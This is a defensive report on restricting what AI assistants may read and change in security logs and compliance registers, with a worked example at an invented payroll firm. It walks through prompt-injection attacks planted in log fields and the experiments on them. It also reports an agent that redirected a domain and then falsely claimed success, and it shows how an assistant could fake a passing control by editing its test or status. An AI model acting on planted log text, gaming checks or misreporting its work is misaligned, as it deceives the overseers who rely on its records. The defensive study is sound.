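# Limiting what AI assistants can read and change in security logs, policy records and control registers

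## What the assistant reads and what a control register is for

An AI assistant for security and compliance work is a language model that an organisation connects to its own systems. Staff can ask it in ordinary language about, for example, a strange sign-in or a coming audit, and it looks up the records and writes an answer. Some assistants can also create or edit records. Microsoft already offers a connection to the security logs in its Sentinel product, and Vanta, which sells audit-preparation software, offers one to its customers' compliance records.

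Machines write enormous numbers of logs recording what happened, while people write far fewer policies and control records, which state what should happen and whether it does.

### Logs and the SIEM

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, which Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, describes a log as a record of events on an organisation's machines, networks or cloud services, with one entry per event. NIST's *Log Management* page still lists the guide as a draft. Operating systems, applications and security software all keep logs. Staff use them to investigate attacks, trace fraud, tune slow systems and check that equipment works as intended.

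A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers log entries from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Security analysts depend on those alerts and also search the SIEM directly. The query language varies from product to product, and much of the appeal of an assistant is that analysts don't have to learn one. Collecting logs centrally also helps because some intruders delete or alter logs to hide their tracks, and a SIEM can protect the central copy (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, 2025).

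The same guidance warns about gaps in log collection. If an organisation forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage user accounts), the SIEM has no logs from the other two. This matters more once an assistant does the searching. If it looks for sign-ins by a departed employee and gets no rows back, that could mean there were none or that the SIEM never received them.

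### Policies, controls and the register

A policy record is an approved policy document with its version, owner, approval and exceptions. GitLab's *Access Management Policy*, which the software company publishes in its staff handbook, requires reviews to confirm that people should keep the access they have. The review steps are in a separate document, the *Access Review Procedure*, which nobody can change without approval from a designated owner.

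A control is a safeguard that an organisation says it operates, such as that review. GitLab says companies write controls down because a claim like "We encrypt data" leaves customers asking which data and how. It also uses one control to meet several outside requirements. The same evidence about a database can serve a SOC 2 audit (a report on a service company's safeguards), an ISO certification and the PCI rules for card payments, so the database engineer only has to provide it once. But an error in one control record can then turn up in all three.

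The control register is the official list of controls, with their owners, status, tests, evidence and exceptions. A compliance platform is software that holds the register alongside the policy records, risks and audit evidence. On Vanta's *Controls Page*, staff map automated tests and documents to each control, and the platform works out a status from them. "OK" means that every mapped test and document passes. "Needs evidence" means that at least one does not, or that nobody has mapped any. Because the status depends on the evidence someone chose to attach, a badly chosen test can pass while the safeguard fails. Platforms also differ in how far people can intervene. Secureframe can generate a status automatically or let staff override it, and staff can mark a control as not applicable if they give a justification.

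Several groups rely on the register, but some can check it better than others. Control owners use it every day. *Assess and manage individual controls*, a help page from another platform, Drata, makes them responsible for maintaining the control, collecting evidence, monitoring tests and supporting audits. Auditors form their own view of a control. Vanta does not show them its status, and at GitLab they are most likely to interview the process owner, the person who carries out the procedure. Customers are the least able to check the register. Vanta shares control status with them through its Trust Center, a page where a company presents its security measures. The status can affect which controls appear there, so a wrong "OK" can reach a customer before any auditor has looked at the control.

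### How a tool call works

A language model by itself only produces text. It needs tools to reach a SIEM or a compliance platform. Tools are functions, such as "search logs" or "update control", that other software runs when the model calls them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop to complete a task.

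Many products now make the connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Microsoft's documentation splits it into a host, which is the AI application itself; a client, which is the component inside the application that keeps a connection open; and an MCP server, which offers the tools and the data. A typical call runs like this:

1. The client collects a description of each tool from the server and puts it in the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it produces anything.
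2. The user's question goes into the context too.
3. The model picks a tool and writes a request, for example "search logs" with a table name, an account name and two dates.
4. The client sends the request to the server, which runs it against the data store using some credential, meaning a sign-in or key that the store accepts.
5. The result comes back as text and the client adds it to the context. The model then makes another request or writes its answer.

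The credential deserves the most attention here because the data store checks only whether the credential permits the requested action, not what the analyst asked. Vanta's credential carries the user's own role and permissions. Microsoft requires a sign-in through Entra, its identity service, and at least the Security reader role. An organisation can also give an assistant a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and then everyone who can talk to the assistant gets the same permissions through it.

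In each case the credential usually allows far more than the question needs. Vanta's connection, for example, can create and update risks, update issues and upload policies, as well as answer questions. If a compliance manager whose role permits all this asks about one failing test, the assistant could still make any of those changes at every step it takes to answer.

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. This can happen because the user's question, the tool descriptions and the retrieved records all reach the model as text in one context, with no reliable mark of who wrote which part. Logs are an obvious place for it because a stranger can add text to a log by typing it into a sign-in form. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

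Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an assistant cannot ignore every instruction it finds while working, because it needs some of them. A tool description, for example, is an instruction from outside. In their other example, an assistant sets out to summarise one software issue, discovers that it depends on a second, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current systems are poor at establishing an instruction's source.

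### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

The usual safeguard against a program that might misbehave is to limit its privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave this idea its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In the first part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they write that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

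Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They add that it also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. They give the military "need-to-know" rule as an example of the principle.

Under fail-safe defaults, a companion principle in the paper, a system should start with no access and list what it permits, instead of starting with full access and listing what it forbids. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a needed item off a list of permissions, a user is refused and complains, whereas the system allows a dangerous item left off a list of prohibitions, and nobody may notice for years.

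Applying least privilege to an ordinary program is at least a well-defined task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which does a fixed set of jobs. Its developer declares which permissions it needs, and an outsider can check that declaration against the code.

An assistant has no such fixed job, because its task is whatever the user just typed. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab's issue tracker that the work is done. Once you have read the request, it is easy to see that the assistant should be allowed only to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but nobody could have specified those permissions the day before. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which needs no write access, something has to work out the new permissions. Wiping the context first is safe but discards what the assistant has learned, while keeping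 it means deciding on new permissions with text from strangers still in the context.

This is probably less of a problem for compliance work than for the browser assistant in that example, which can reach anything the user has open. Vanta lists fourteen common uses of its connection, such as finding who has not finished an access review or which systems an employee can enter. Thirteen only read data, and the other drafts a risk record from a failing control. This is a vendor's list, not a measurement of what customers do, but it suggests that an organisation could set permissions in advance for a modest number of task types and accept having to refuse an occasional unusual question.

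It can't settle in advance what a particular sentence means. "Why is this control failing?" is a request to read, but "Can you sort this control out before the audit?" might be a request to read the record, edit it, or fix the underlying problem, and the person typing it may not have decided which.

### A failing test at Pellworth Payroll

Pellworth Payroll is an invented company that runs payroll for other businesses. Its compliance platform holds 120 controls. Its SIEM holds 40 log tables, each containing one type of entry, and keeps them for 365 days.

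One of the 120 controls is called "quarterly access review". Every three months, managers confirm that each person with access to Pellworth's six most important systems still needs it. The procedure follows GitLab's in outline:

- Someone exports a dated list of accounts and compares it with the list of current staff.
- System owners and managers confirm each person's access or flag it for removal.
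- IT removes the flagged access, and someone saves proof that it has gone.
- If a flagged account belongs to a person who has left, someone checks whether anyone used it after that person's last day.

GitLab's compliance team can open requests to remove access but cannot carry them out, which is an example of separation of duties. Pellworth also copies this rule and GitLab's deadline. GitLab expects every part of a review, including removals, to finish within the quarter, and warns that an incomplete review would likely count as ineffective.

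Pellworth's automated test runs the day after each quarter ends and checks for six completed reviews. On 1 October 2026 it finds five, and the control's status changes to "needs evidence". An analyst asks the assistant why the test is failing.

The analyst does not yet know that the cause is the payroll database. Its reviewer flagged the account of a contractor who left on 14 August, but IT has not acted on the removal request, so the review is still open. To find this out and explain it properly, the assistant has to read six things. One is the record of the review, which in a platform such as Vanta's *Access reviews* has an owner, a status and assigned reviewers who add the evidence.

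| What the assistant must read | What it needs to find there |
|---|---|
| Control record for "quarterly access review" | The wording, the owner, the tests and documents mapped to it |
| Result of the failing test | What the test checks, and which system fell short |
| Third-quarter access review | Its status, its reviewers, the flagged account and the state of the removal request |
| Access management policy | How often reviews must happen, and any approved exception |
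| Log table of account changes | Whether anyone has disabled the contractor's account, and when |
| Log table of sign-ins | Whether anyone has used the account since 14 August |

The assistant reads one of the 120 controls and, in two of the 40 log tables, only the entries about one account since mid-August. It does not read the salaries in the payroll database.

An assistant with write access could change the control record by overriding its status, if the platform allows it, or by removing the failing test so that all the remaining evidence passes. It could instead mark the open review as complete, so that the test would pass the next time it ran. Any of these changes would make the warning go away, but the contractor's account would still work.

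Changing the register would be proper if the cause were slightly different. Suppose IT had disabled the account in September and the reviewer had finished, but nobody had attached the proof. Then the safeguard worked, the register is wrong, and someone should correct it. The analyst's screen would show the status "needs evidence" in both cases.

Saltzer and Schroeder treat unauthorised reading and unauthorised modification as separate violations, and note that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. Their airline example shows that permissions to read and to change can also be granted separately. A reservation agent may cancel the booking of any passenger whose name he can supply, but may not print the passenger list, while a boarding agent may print the list for his own flights. Pellworth likewise has to decide separately what its assistant may read and what it may change.

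## How text in a log can mislead or redirect the assistant

The sign-in log that Pellworth's assistant has to read contains text that people outside Pellworth chose. The server works out the time and result of each sign-in itself, but it copies the attempted username from whatever the person typed. It also copies the user agent, a line of text meant to identify the browser or other program, which whoever runs the program can set to anything. Web logs store the requested address in the same way. People can write in these fields without a Pellworth account because the server also records failed attempts.

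OWASP's *Log Injection*, a page the software security nonprofit last revised in 2019, warns that attackers can forge log entries through input that a program does not check. Forged entries could deceive analysts before AI assistants existed, but a language model may also treat them as instructions.

Logs are an unusually convenient place for prompt injection. An attacker who uses a web page has to plant text where the assistant will later look. Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that a SIEM collects an attacker's traffic by design, so the request that carries the attack can also carry the text that hides it. Ordinary customers can also get text into error logs, because an application that fails on some input often repeats that input in its error message, as Shah notes in *LogJack* (2026).

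Logs can hold a lot of such text. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a test of the 20-character limit that Windows reportedly places on usernames. A failed sign-in with 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain field left all 240 in the event log. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes a test on OpenClaw, an AI agent that can troubleshoot itself by reading its own logs. Web request headers carried nearly 15 KB into those logs, enough for about 2,500 words. OpenClaw detected the planted text during that test and refused to act on it, and its maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

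Some of this text never reaches an assistant intact, because log software shortens and reformats fields. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogues which attacker-written fields survive in a working SIEM and tests whether they can steer the assistants built on it. The aims Seymour considers include hiding an attack, sending analysts on a decoy investigation, and stopping the assistant from reaching any conclusion.

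Other records share this weakness. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists tickets, operating instructions and chat transcripts as untrusted input, since any of them may be out of date or malicious. For a compliance team, the reason an employee gives for needing an exception also belongs on that list.

### A false answer or an unwanted action

Text planted in a log can lead the assistant to a false conclusion, for example that nobody has used the departed contractor's account. This can happen even if the assistant has only read access. Planted text can also lead the assistant to do something nobody asked for, such as changing a setting, but only if the assistant has a tool that can make changes.

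In September 2025, LevelBlue's SpiderLabs research team published demonstrations of log text leading models to false conclusions. In one, text in the user agent of a web request led a model to report the wrong source address in its summary, without mentioning the change. The same method worked on a different model through the username in a failed remote login.

A third demonstration used the long Windows fields. The model's summary attributed a failed sign-in to an unrelated payroll workstation and advised analysts to check the false address for malicious activity. An attacker could use this to keep the security team busy while working elsewhere. Each demonstration consists of one log entry and one successful response, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

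LevelBlue at first withheld the Windows case while it contacted the vendor. Its 2026 follow-up, *Scenario 3*, names the vendor as Microsoft and says Microsoft's security response centre did not think the issue met the threshold for immediate servicing. The consultant had asked about the length of the username and domain fields. Because LevelBlue concealed which models it used, neither the demonstration nor Microsoft's reply shows whether Microsoft's own assistants can be fooled this way.

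### How often planted text hides an attack

Pandey and Bhujang measured success rates for one model, gpt-4o-mini, which was small and already rather old when they tested it. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them, or recommend a response. For each task, they generated 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database. They planted text in each of those 120 entries, in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could write to.

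They tried four styles of planted text:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from the security team;
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log and the start of an official verdict;
- an order dressed up to look like encoded data.

They tested each style against four levels of defence on the three tasks, which makes 48 conditions. The first level had no defence. The second put labels around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the labels and added either a keyword filter on the input or a fixed set of permitted outputs.

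An attack on the classifier succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, and an attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the summary followed the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended with a false all-clear.

Direct orders did badly, with no success against the classifier and at most 15% anywhere else. The imitation of encoded data never worked. These failures are also useful as a check on the experiment, since they show that gpt-4o-mini could recognise the attacks when the added text was ineffective. The other two styles worked much better:

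| Task and style of planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
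| Recommend a response: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The model was most vulnerable to planted text when writing summaries, the task analysts are most likely to give it. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that planted text can influence more decisions in a summary, because the model has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt.

They also found that forged structure hardly ever produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary. The usual failure was to omit the attack or play it down. A monitoring program that searched summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of them. (Their one printed example of a successful attack does call the entry benign, so the scoring may have been stricter than it sounds.)

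Across all attacks and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs. Those averages include the two styles that barely worked even with no defence. An attacker would presumably use the styles that work, false authority and forged structure, and for those the figures in the table average about 50% with no defence and 24% with fixed outputs.

Adding defences did not always help. Attacks that claimed false authority fooled the classifier 15% of the time with labelled fields, but 33% of the time when fixed outputs were added. With 120 attacks per condition, each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so this increase is probably real, but the difference between 15% and 22% may not be.

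Other experiments have produced very different success rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, built a test set called LogInject with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. They used the adversarial entries to try to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information and take over the output of three commercial models. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at their peak. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, an attack on five open models summarizing logs succeeded in only 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across nine conditions.

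These figures come from different models, attacks and definitions of success, so averaging them would be meaningless. But they do rule out relying on an undefended model to spot planted text by itself.

Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it. This worked 76.4% of the time. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injection attacks more generally, notes that catching a split attack may require linking information from several sources. Limiting the length of each field would therefore not be enough if an attacker can send more requests.

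The layered defence filtered the input, strengthened the prompt and checked the output. It cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. Someone attacking a log assistant can try again with almost no effort, so this result is less reassuring than it would be for a spam filter.

### When the assistant can run commands

In the LogJack experiment, Shah tested for unwanted actions by giving eight models cloud logs, error reports and similar records, along with tools for running commands. Thirty-two of the records contained a planted command, often presented as the documented fix for an error. Another ten contained realistic errors and no attack. Shah ran each record five times per model under each set of instructions, which gave 160 attack trials for each combination of model and instructions. The test software intercepted every command before it could do damage.

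When the instructions said that the model could investigate and fix problems, the results were:

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
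| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some of the harmless records described incidents that staff had already resolved and listed the repair steps. Shah included them to test whether a model would repeat those steps. In the harmless trials, shown in the last column, Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 and Claude Opus in 9. An assistant that does this is unsafe to connect to a change tool, even if no attacker ever writes to the log.

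The wording of a planted command strongly affected whether a model ran it. GPT-4o ignored one crude command in all five trials, but it ran another in all five when the text cited an invented internal procedure. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that the logs documented the resolution. Compliance records are full of procedure numbers and approved fixes, so an attacker could easily make a planted command look like a routine entry.

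Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but in 31 trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

Adding an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes reduced the rate at which most models ran the planted command to nearly zero. Gemini's rate fell to 1.9% and six other models' rates fell to under 1%, including four at zero. Llama still ran the command in 30.0% of trials. The instruction is clearly worth including, but whether it works depends on the model, while a refusal by the server or data store applies regardless of the model.

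Planted text can mislead an assistant without containing a command. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, examines assistants that read logs and performance measurements and then repair computer systems. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) describes how false measurements could lead such assistants to make harmful repairs, including replacing a software package with an older, vulnerable version. Telling a model to ignore instructions in the data does little when false data alone makes the wrong repair look reasonable.

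### Whether these figures apply to newer models

The oldest figures probably overstate the danger from simple attacks on a current model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that, on alerts with no planted text, gpt-4o-mini correctly told true alarms from false ones in 75% of 100 cases, against 98% for GPT-5 and 96% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On a second set of 35 alerts, gpt-4o-mini was right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that reads logs better does not necessarily resist planted text better, but gpt-4o-mini's 68% and 96% are unlikely to be good forecasts for a model released in 2026.

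*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of Gemini 4, one of Google's newest models, and a smaller flash-lite model. The test ran each simulated case with and without planted text, so that a changed verdict could be traced to the text. The planted text was in fields such as command lines, the titles of code changes and employees' written reasons for emergency access.

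When half of the writable fields carried planted text, flash-lite read it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 read it in 7, and neither model closed a case because of it. In a harder version of the test, with planted text in every writable field of the attack's own events, flash-lite wrongly closed one case and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and escalated cases with planted text as malicious.

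These results are encouraging, but they come from few cases. No failures in 13 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of around 20%, and no failures in 7 with a rate of about a third. The planted text also consisted mostly of fixed orders, which had already failed against gpt-4o-mini's classifier and which *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* calls a weak test. Gemini 4's response to a convincing claim of authority remains largely untested.

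The attacker's effort can make a large difference, even against the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of Shah's planted commands in 160 trials. But at DEF CON in August 2026, researchers from Tenet, a company that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated an attack they call GhostJacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that it succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

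The attack begins with a web request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and logs. When an analyst asks the agent to review the blocked request, text in the log leads the agent to redirect the company's domain to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then falsely reports the issue as resolved.

The tools and test conditions differed from Shah's, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, its researchers could tailor their text to one product. In a separate laboratory test, they had one AI session write an attack on another, and each refusal gave the first session clues about what wording would get through. A fixed set of 32 attacks can't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps revising the text.

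### What filters catch

Logs can be scanned for planted text before the assistant reads them, but general-purpose filters did very badly at this in Shah's experiment. Microsoft's Azure filter caught 1 of the 32 planted commands, Google's caught none, and Amazon's does not inspect the results of tool calls. An open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. The filters did detect the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text, so the timestamps and error messages apparently made the commands look like normal operations. In reply to Shah's report, Google said that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety filters.

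Filters designed for security logs have scored better. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, asked a model to distinguish logs that describe an attack from logs that contain orders to the assistant. Their filter raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. However, they built the attacks mainly from public collections of harmful requests, inserted into text formatted like logs. A request for something dangerous looks more out of place in a sign-in record than a false note from the security team does.

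The filter also raised median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a harmless request now needed three model calls instead of one. An analyst waiting for one answer could tolerate this delay, but the filter would be too slow to run on every line in a SIEM.

Filters that look for known phrases are fast and need less computing power than model-based filters, but they miss most attacks. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) found that a pattern filter inside the SIEM caught 3 of 20 attacks, while a model-based filter caught 18. One of the two attacks the model-based filter missed took over the assistant.

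Filtering creates a problem in security work because planted text is evidence. Somebody who writes instructions to an AI assistant in a sign-in field is almost certainly malicious, and an analyst needs to know about it. If the filter silently deletes the text, the analyst loses that warning. If it blocks the whole entry, an attacker can hide an entry from the assistant by adding suspicious text to it. Gazani and colleagues handle this better by moving the text into a separate field, neutralising it in the version the model reads, and alerting the security team.

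### What removing write tools leaves

Removing every tool that can change something prevents text in a log from triggering unwanted actions. Shah points out that a debugging agent that can only read logs cannot grant an attacker new privileges or run the attacker's code, whatever the logs contain. With this restriction at Pellworth, planted text could not change the control's status or close the access review. The tools removed have to include those that send data elsewhere, because an assistant that can email a report or fetch any web address can still leak what it reads.

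An assistant with no tools can still reach false conclusions. The model in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment had none, and forged structure still misled it in 96% of its undefended summaries.

If someone used the contractor's old password to sign in to Pellworth's payroll database on 3 September, with a program whose user agent included a claim that the security team had approved a test, the assistant might accept this claim and tell the analyst that there had been no unauthorised use since 14 August. The analyst might then write this in the access review and attach it as evidence. No restriction on the assistant's write access would prevent this, because the analyst, who is authorised to edit the record, would be the one adding the false statement to the compliance platform.

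### Protecting the conclusion

The first remedy is to mark where each piece of text came from. Pandey and Bhujang's simple labelled fields cut the success rate of false authority against the classifier from 68% to 15%, but cut that of forged structure in summaries only from 96% to 75%. A label is only text, so an attacker can convincingly imitate one. Software can prevent this by escaping the field first, which means replacing the characters that mark the start and end of a label with harmless equivalents. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping raw fields by default, though they did not test it separately.

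There is some evidence that cleaning data according to its structure works. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this method blocked the attacks Pasquini and colleagues developed, without hurting the assistants' normal performance.

The record of where text came from also has to stay with it whenever one system passes it to another. In Tenet's attack on Sentry, an error-tracking service, Sentry's AI agent read a false report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. A coding agent then trusted the finding because it came from Sentry. A label such as "text from an outside user" would have helped only if it had stayed with the proposed fix, and summaries tend to drop such details.

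As a second remedy, Pandey and Bhujang propose that a model should have to cite the specific fields that support any judgement that an entry is harmless. Ordinary software can then check that each cited field exists and that its value matches, and reject the judgement if it relies on something an outsider wrote. In the Pellworth example, the claim about an approved test would fail because it came from the user agent. A real approval would be in a ticket or an exception record, which the assistant could cite.

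Checking that a cited event exists does not show that it is relevant. In the test on Gemini 4 and flash-lite, neither model cited an event that did not exist, but on real attacks only 68% and 56% of the cited events, respectively, belonged to the attack.

Models also leave out evidence they have found. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on investigating long-running intrusions and writing reports with citations. On average, they retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could reveal, but their citations supported only 25.0%. A strict citation rule would therefore send many correct conclusions back for more work. That extra work seems justified when the conclusion is "harmless", since that answer usually ends the investigation.

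The third remedy is to give the model a short list of permitted answers. This stops it from writing a smooth paragraph that leaves out the attack, and it produced the lowest average attack success rate in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. Planted text can still influence which answer the model picks, as the 33% success rate for false authority shows. The list should include an answer for incomplete evidence. Without one, the assistant has to choose between "used" and "not used" even when the SIEM never received some of the logs.

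Pellworth can combine these remedies fairly easily because its question about the contractor is narrow. The log search returns the time, account, result and source address of each sign-in, and leaves out the user agent, which is not needed to answer the question. The software counts the successful sign-ins since 14 August and shows the analyst the number directly. The assistant may answer only "used", "not used" or "records incomplete", and must cite the rows it relied on. If it answers "not used" when the count is one, the software rejects the answer and shows the analyst the sign-in from 3 September.

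A broad request for a summary of the week's suspicious activity is harder to protect, because no single count can answer it and the analyst may need to see the user agents and web addresses that Pellworth left out. For such requests, the assistant's summary should serve only as a guide to the original entries, and a person should read those entries before anyone dismisses a serious alert.

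## What goes wrong when an assistant can change control records

The false statement about the contractor's account reached Pellworth's compliance platform because an analyst copied it there. An assistant with write access can put the same statement into the register before anyone has read it.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant using a person's credential lacks the judgement that normally limits how the person uses it. Millstone and colleagues tested assistants on mock copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and requests. When only a prompt restrained the assistants, 57.6% of trials in the main comparison ended in a failure. Failures included trials in which the assistant only saw protected data, and some tasks were deliberate attacks, so the figure doesn't estimate how often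 an assistant corrupts a record. Millstone and colleagues also work for Redpanda, which runs its own version of the safeguard they were testing. Still, the result gives little reason to expect instructions alone to keep an assistant within its job.

### Ranking writes by consequence

A single "edit" permission can cover changes that do very different amounts of harm. The table lists eight kinds of write, from least to most serious.

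| Write | What a wrong one does | How it would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a note | Misleads whoever reads it, including the assistant in a later session | Someone compares the note with the records it describes |
| Changing a control's status | Hides a failing safeguard, or reports a working one as broken | The next test contradicts it, unless the new status overrides the test |
| Replacing evidence | Attaches the wrong proof and removes the right one | Someone opens the file or compares it with the earlier version |
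| Editing a test or its scope | Makes every later result wrong in the same way | Someone rereads the test's definition |
| Granting an exception | Turns a failure into an approved state | The exception expires, or the person responsible for the risk does not recognise it |
| Changing an owner or approver | Sends warnings and approval requests to the wrong person | The previous owner notices that the messages have stopped |
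| Deleting history | Removes the means of finding and reversing other wrong writes | A copy kept elsewhere does not match |
| Changing the assistant's own permissions | Makes all the other writes possible | Someone reviews its permissions or a separate log of changes to them |

The order depends mainly on how much of the register's normal checking would still work after the mistake. A wrong note leaves all of it working, since the platform calculates nothing from notes, but it can still do harm. If the assistant writes "sign-in on 3 September was an approved test" in the control record, then in next quarter's session it will find that claim in Pellworth's own register, with no sign that it came from a stranger's user agent string.

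A wrong status can last for months. Pellworth's test runs the day after each quarter ends, so if the assistant overrides the status on 2 October, no new result could contradict it until 1 January.

Editing the test is worse than overriding its result. Suppose the assistant removes the payroll database from the list of systems that the test covers. The test now checks for only five completed reviews, finds all five and passes. It will pass again next quarter for the same reason, and the platform will show a real test result, with no override for a reader to notice.

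Exceptions differ from the writes above them in the table because they are decisions as well as records. *Human-in-the-Loop Compliance*, an article by the compliance software vendor Redoubt Forge, argues that someone with the authority to accept a risk should approve any exception to policy, give a reason and set an end date. Its argument is based on accountability, because an official who signs for a risk, unlike software, can face legal consequences for a bad decision.

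When an assistant records the wrong owner or approver for a control, the harm comes later. Suppose it names a departed contractor as the owner of the access review control. The control looks the same as before, but the next warning goes to an account that nobody reads.

The last two writes are the most dangerous because they undermine the controls that would reveal or prevent the others. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards, recommends that organisations prevent ordinary users from disabling, circumventing or altering security controls. Under its strictest form of access control, a user or program also cannot change the access rules or pass its privileges to anyone else. An assistant running on an administrator's credential could do both.

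An organisation can make some writes less harmful. If the platform keeps every earlier version of a piece of evidence where the assistant can't change or delete it, someone can undo a replacement in a minute. Without those versions, a careless replacement may destroy the only proof that Pellworth carried out a review.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that nobody both makes and approves a sensitive change. Pellworth's rule for removing access, copied from GitLab, is one example.

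NIST's catalogue lists separation of duties as control AC-5. It requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separate people and then set permissions to match. The purpose is to make it hard for a dishonest employee to abuse their access without an accomplice. For example, NIST says that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit function.

An assistant that judges whether a control works and then records its own judgement breaks this rule. At Pellworth, it might read the third-quarter access review, wrongly conclude that the reviewers had finished, and mark the review complete. The automated test would then count six completed reviews and pass, and the control's status would change to "OK". An auditor would see three consistent records, all based on the same mistaken reading by the assistant.

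Letting an automated test assess a control and record the result is safer than letting an assistant do so, because a person wrote the test beforehand, other people can inspect it, and it gives the same result whenever it gets the same data. Nobody can make it record a pass by typing persuasive text into a sign-in form. An assistant that only triggers the test keeps these protections, but they are lost if it replaces the test with its own judgment.

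Checking permissions one system at a time can miss violations of AC-5, NIST's separation-of-duties control, which NIST warns can span several systems. Pellworth's ticket system might reasonably let the assistant close a removal request, and its compliance platform might reasonably let it attach evidence. With both permissions, the assistant could close the request while the contractor's account still worked, then attach the closed request as proof of removal.

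A service account can also let people get around the rule without meaning to. If an analyst may not close an access review but the assistant may, the analyst can ask the assistant to close it. NIST's catalogue describes this risk for software in general, where a program with more privileges than its users may indirectly give them those privileges.

Two people may not provide two independent checks on a change if both rely on the same assistant. Text planted in a log can mislead both the employee who uses the assistant to prepare the change and the manager who asks it whether the change looks right. The manager's approval adds little protection unless the manager also looks at the underlying records.

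CM-5, the catalogue's control on who may make changes, requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on changes to a system. NIST explains that only qualified and authorised people should be able to start such changes. NIST wrote CM-5 with hardware, software and operating procedures in mind, so applying it to a control register takes some interpretation. It fits a test definition, which is close to software configuration, better than it fits a note.

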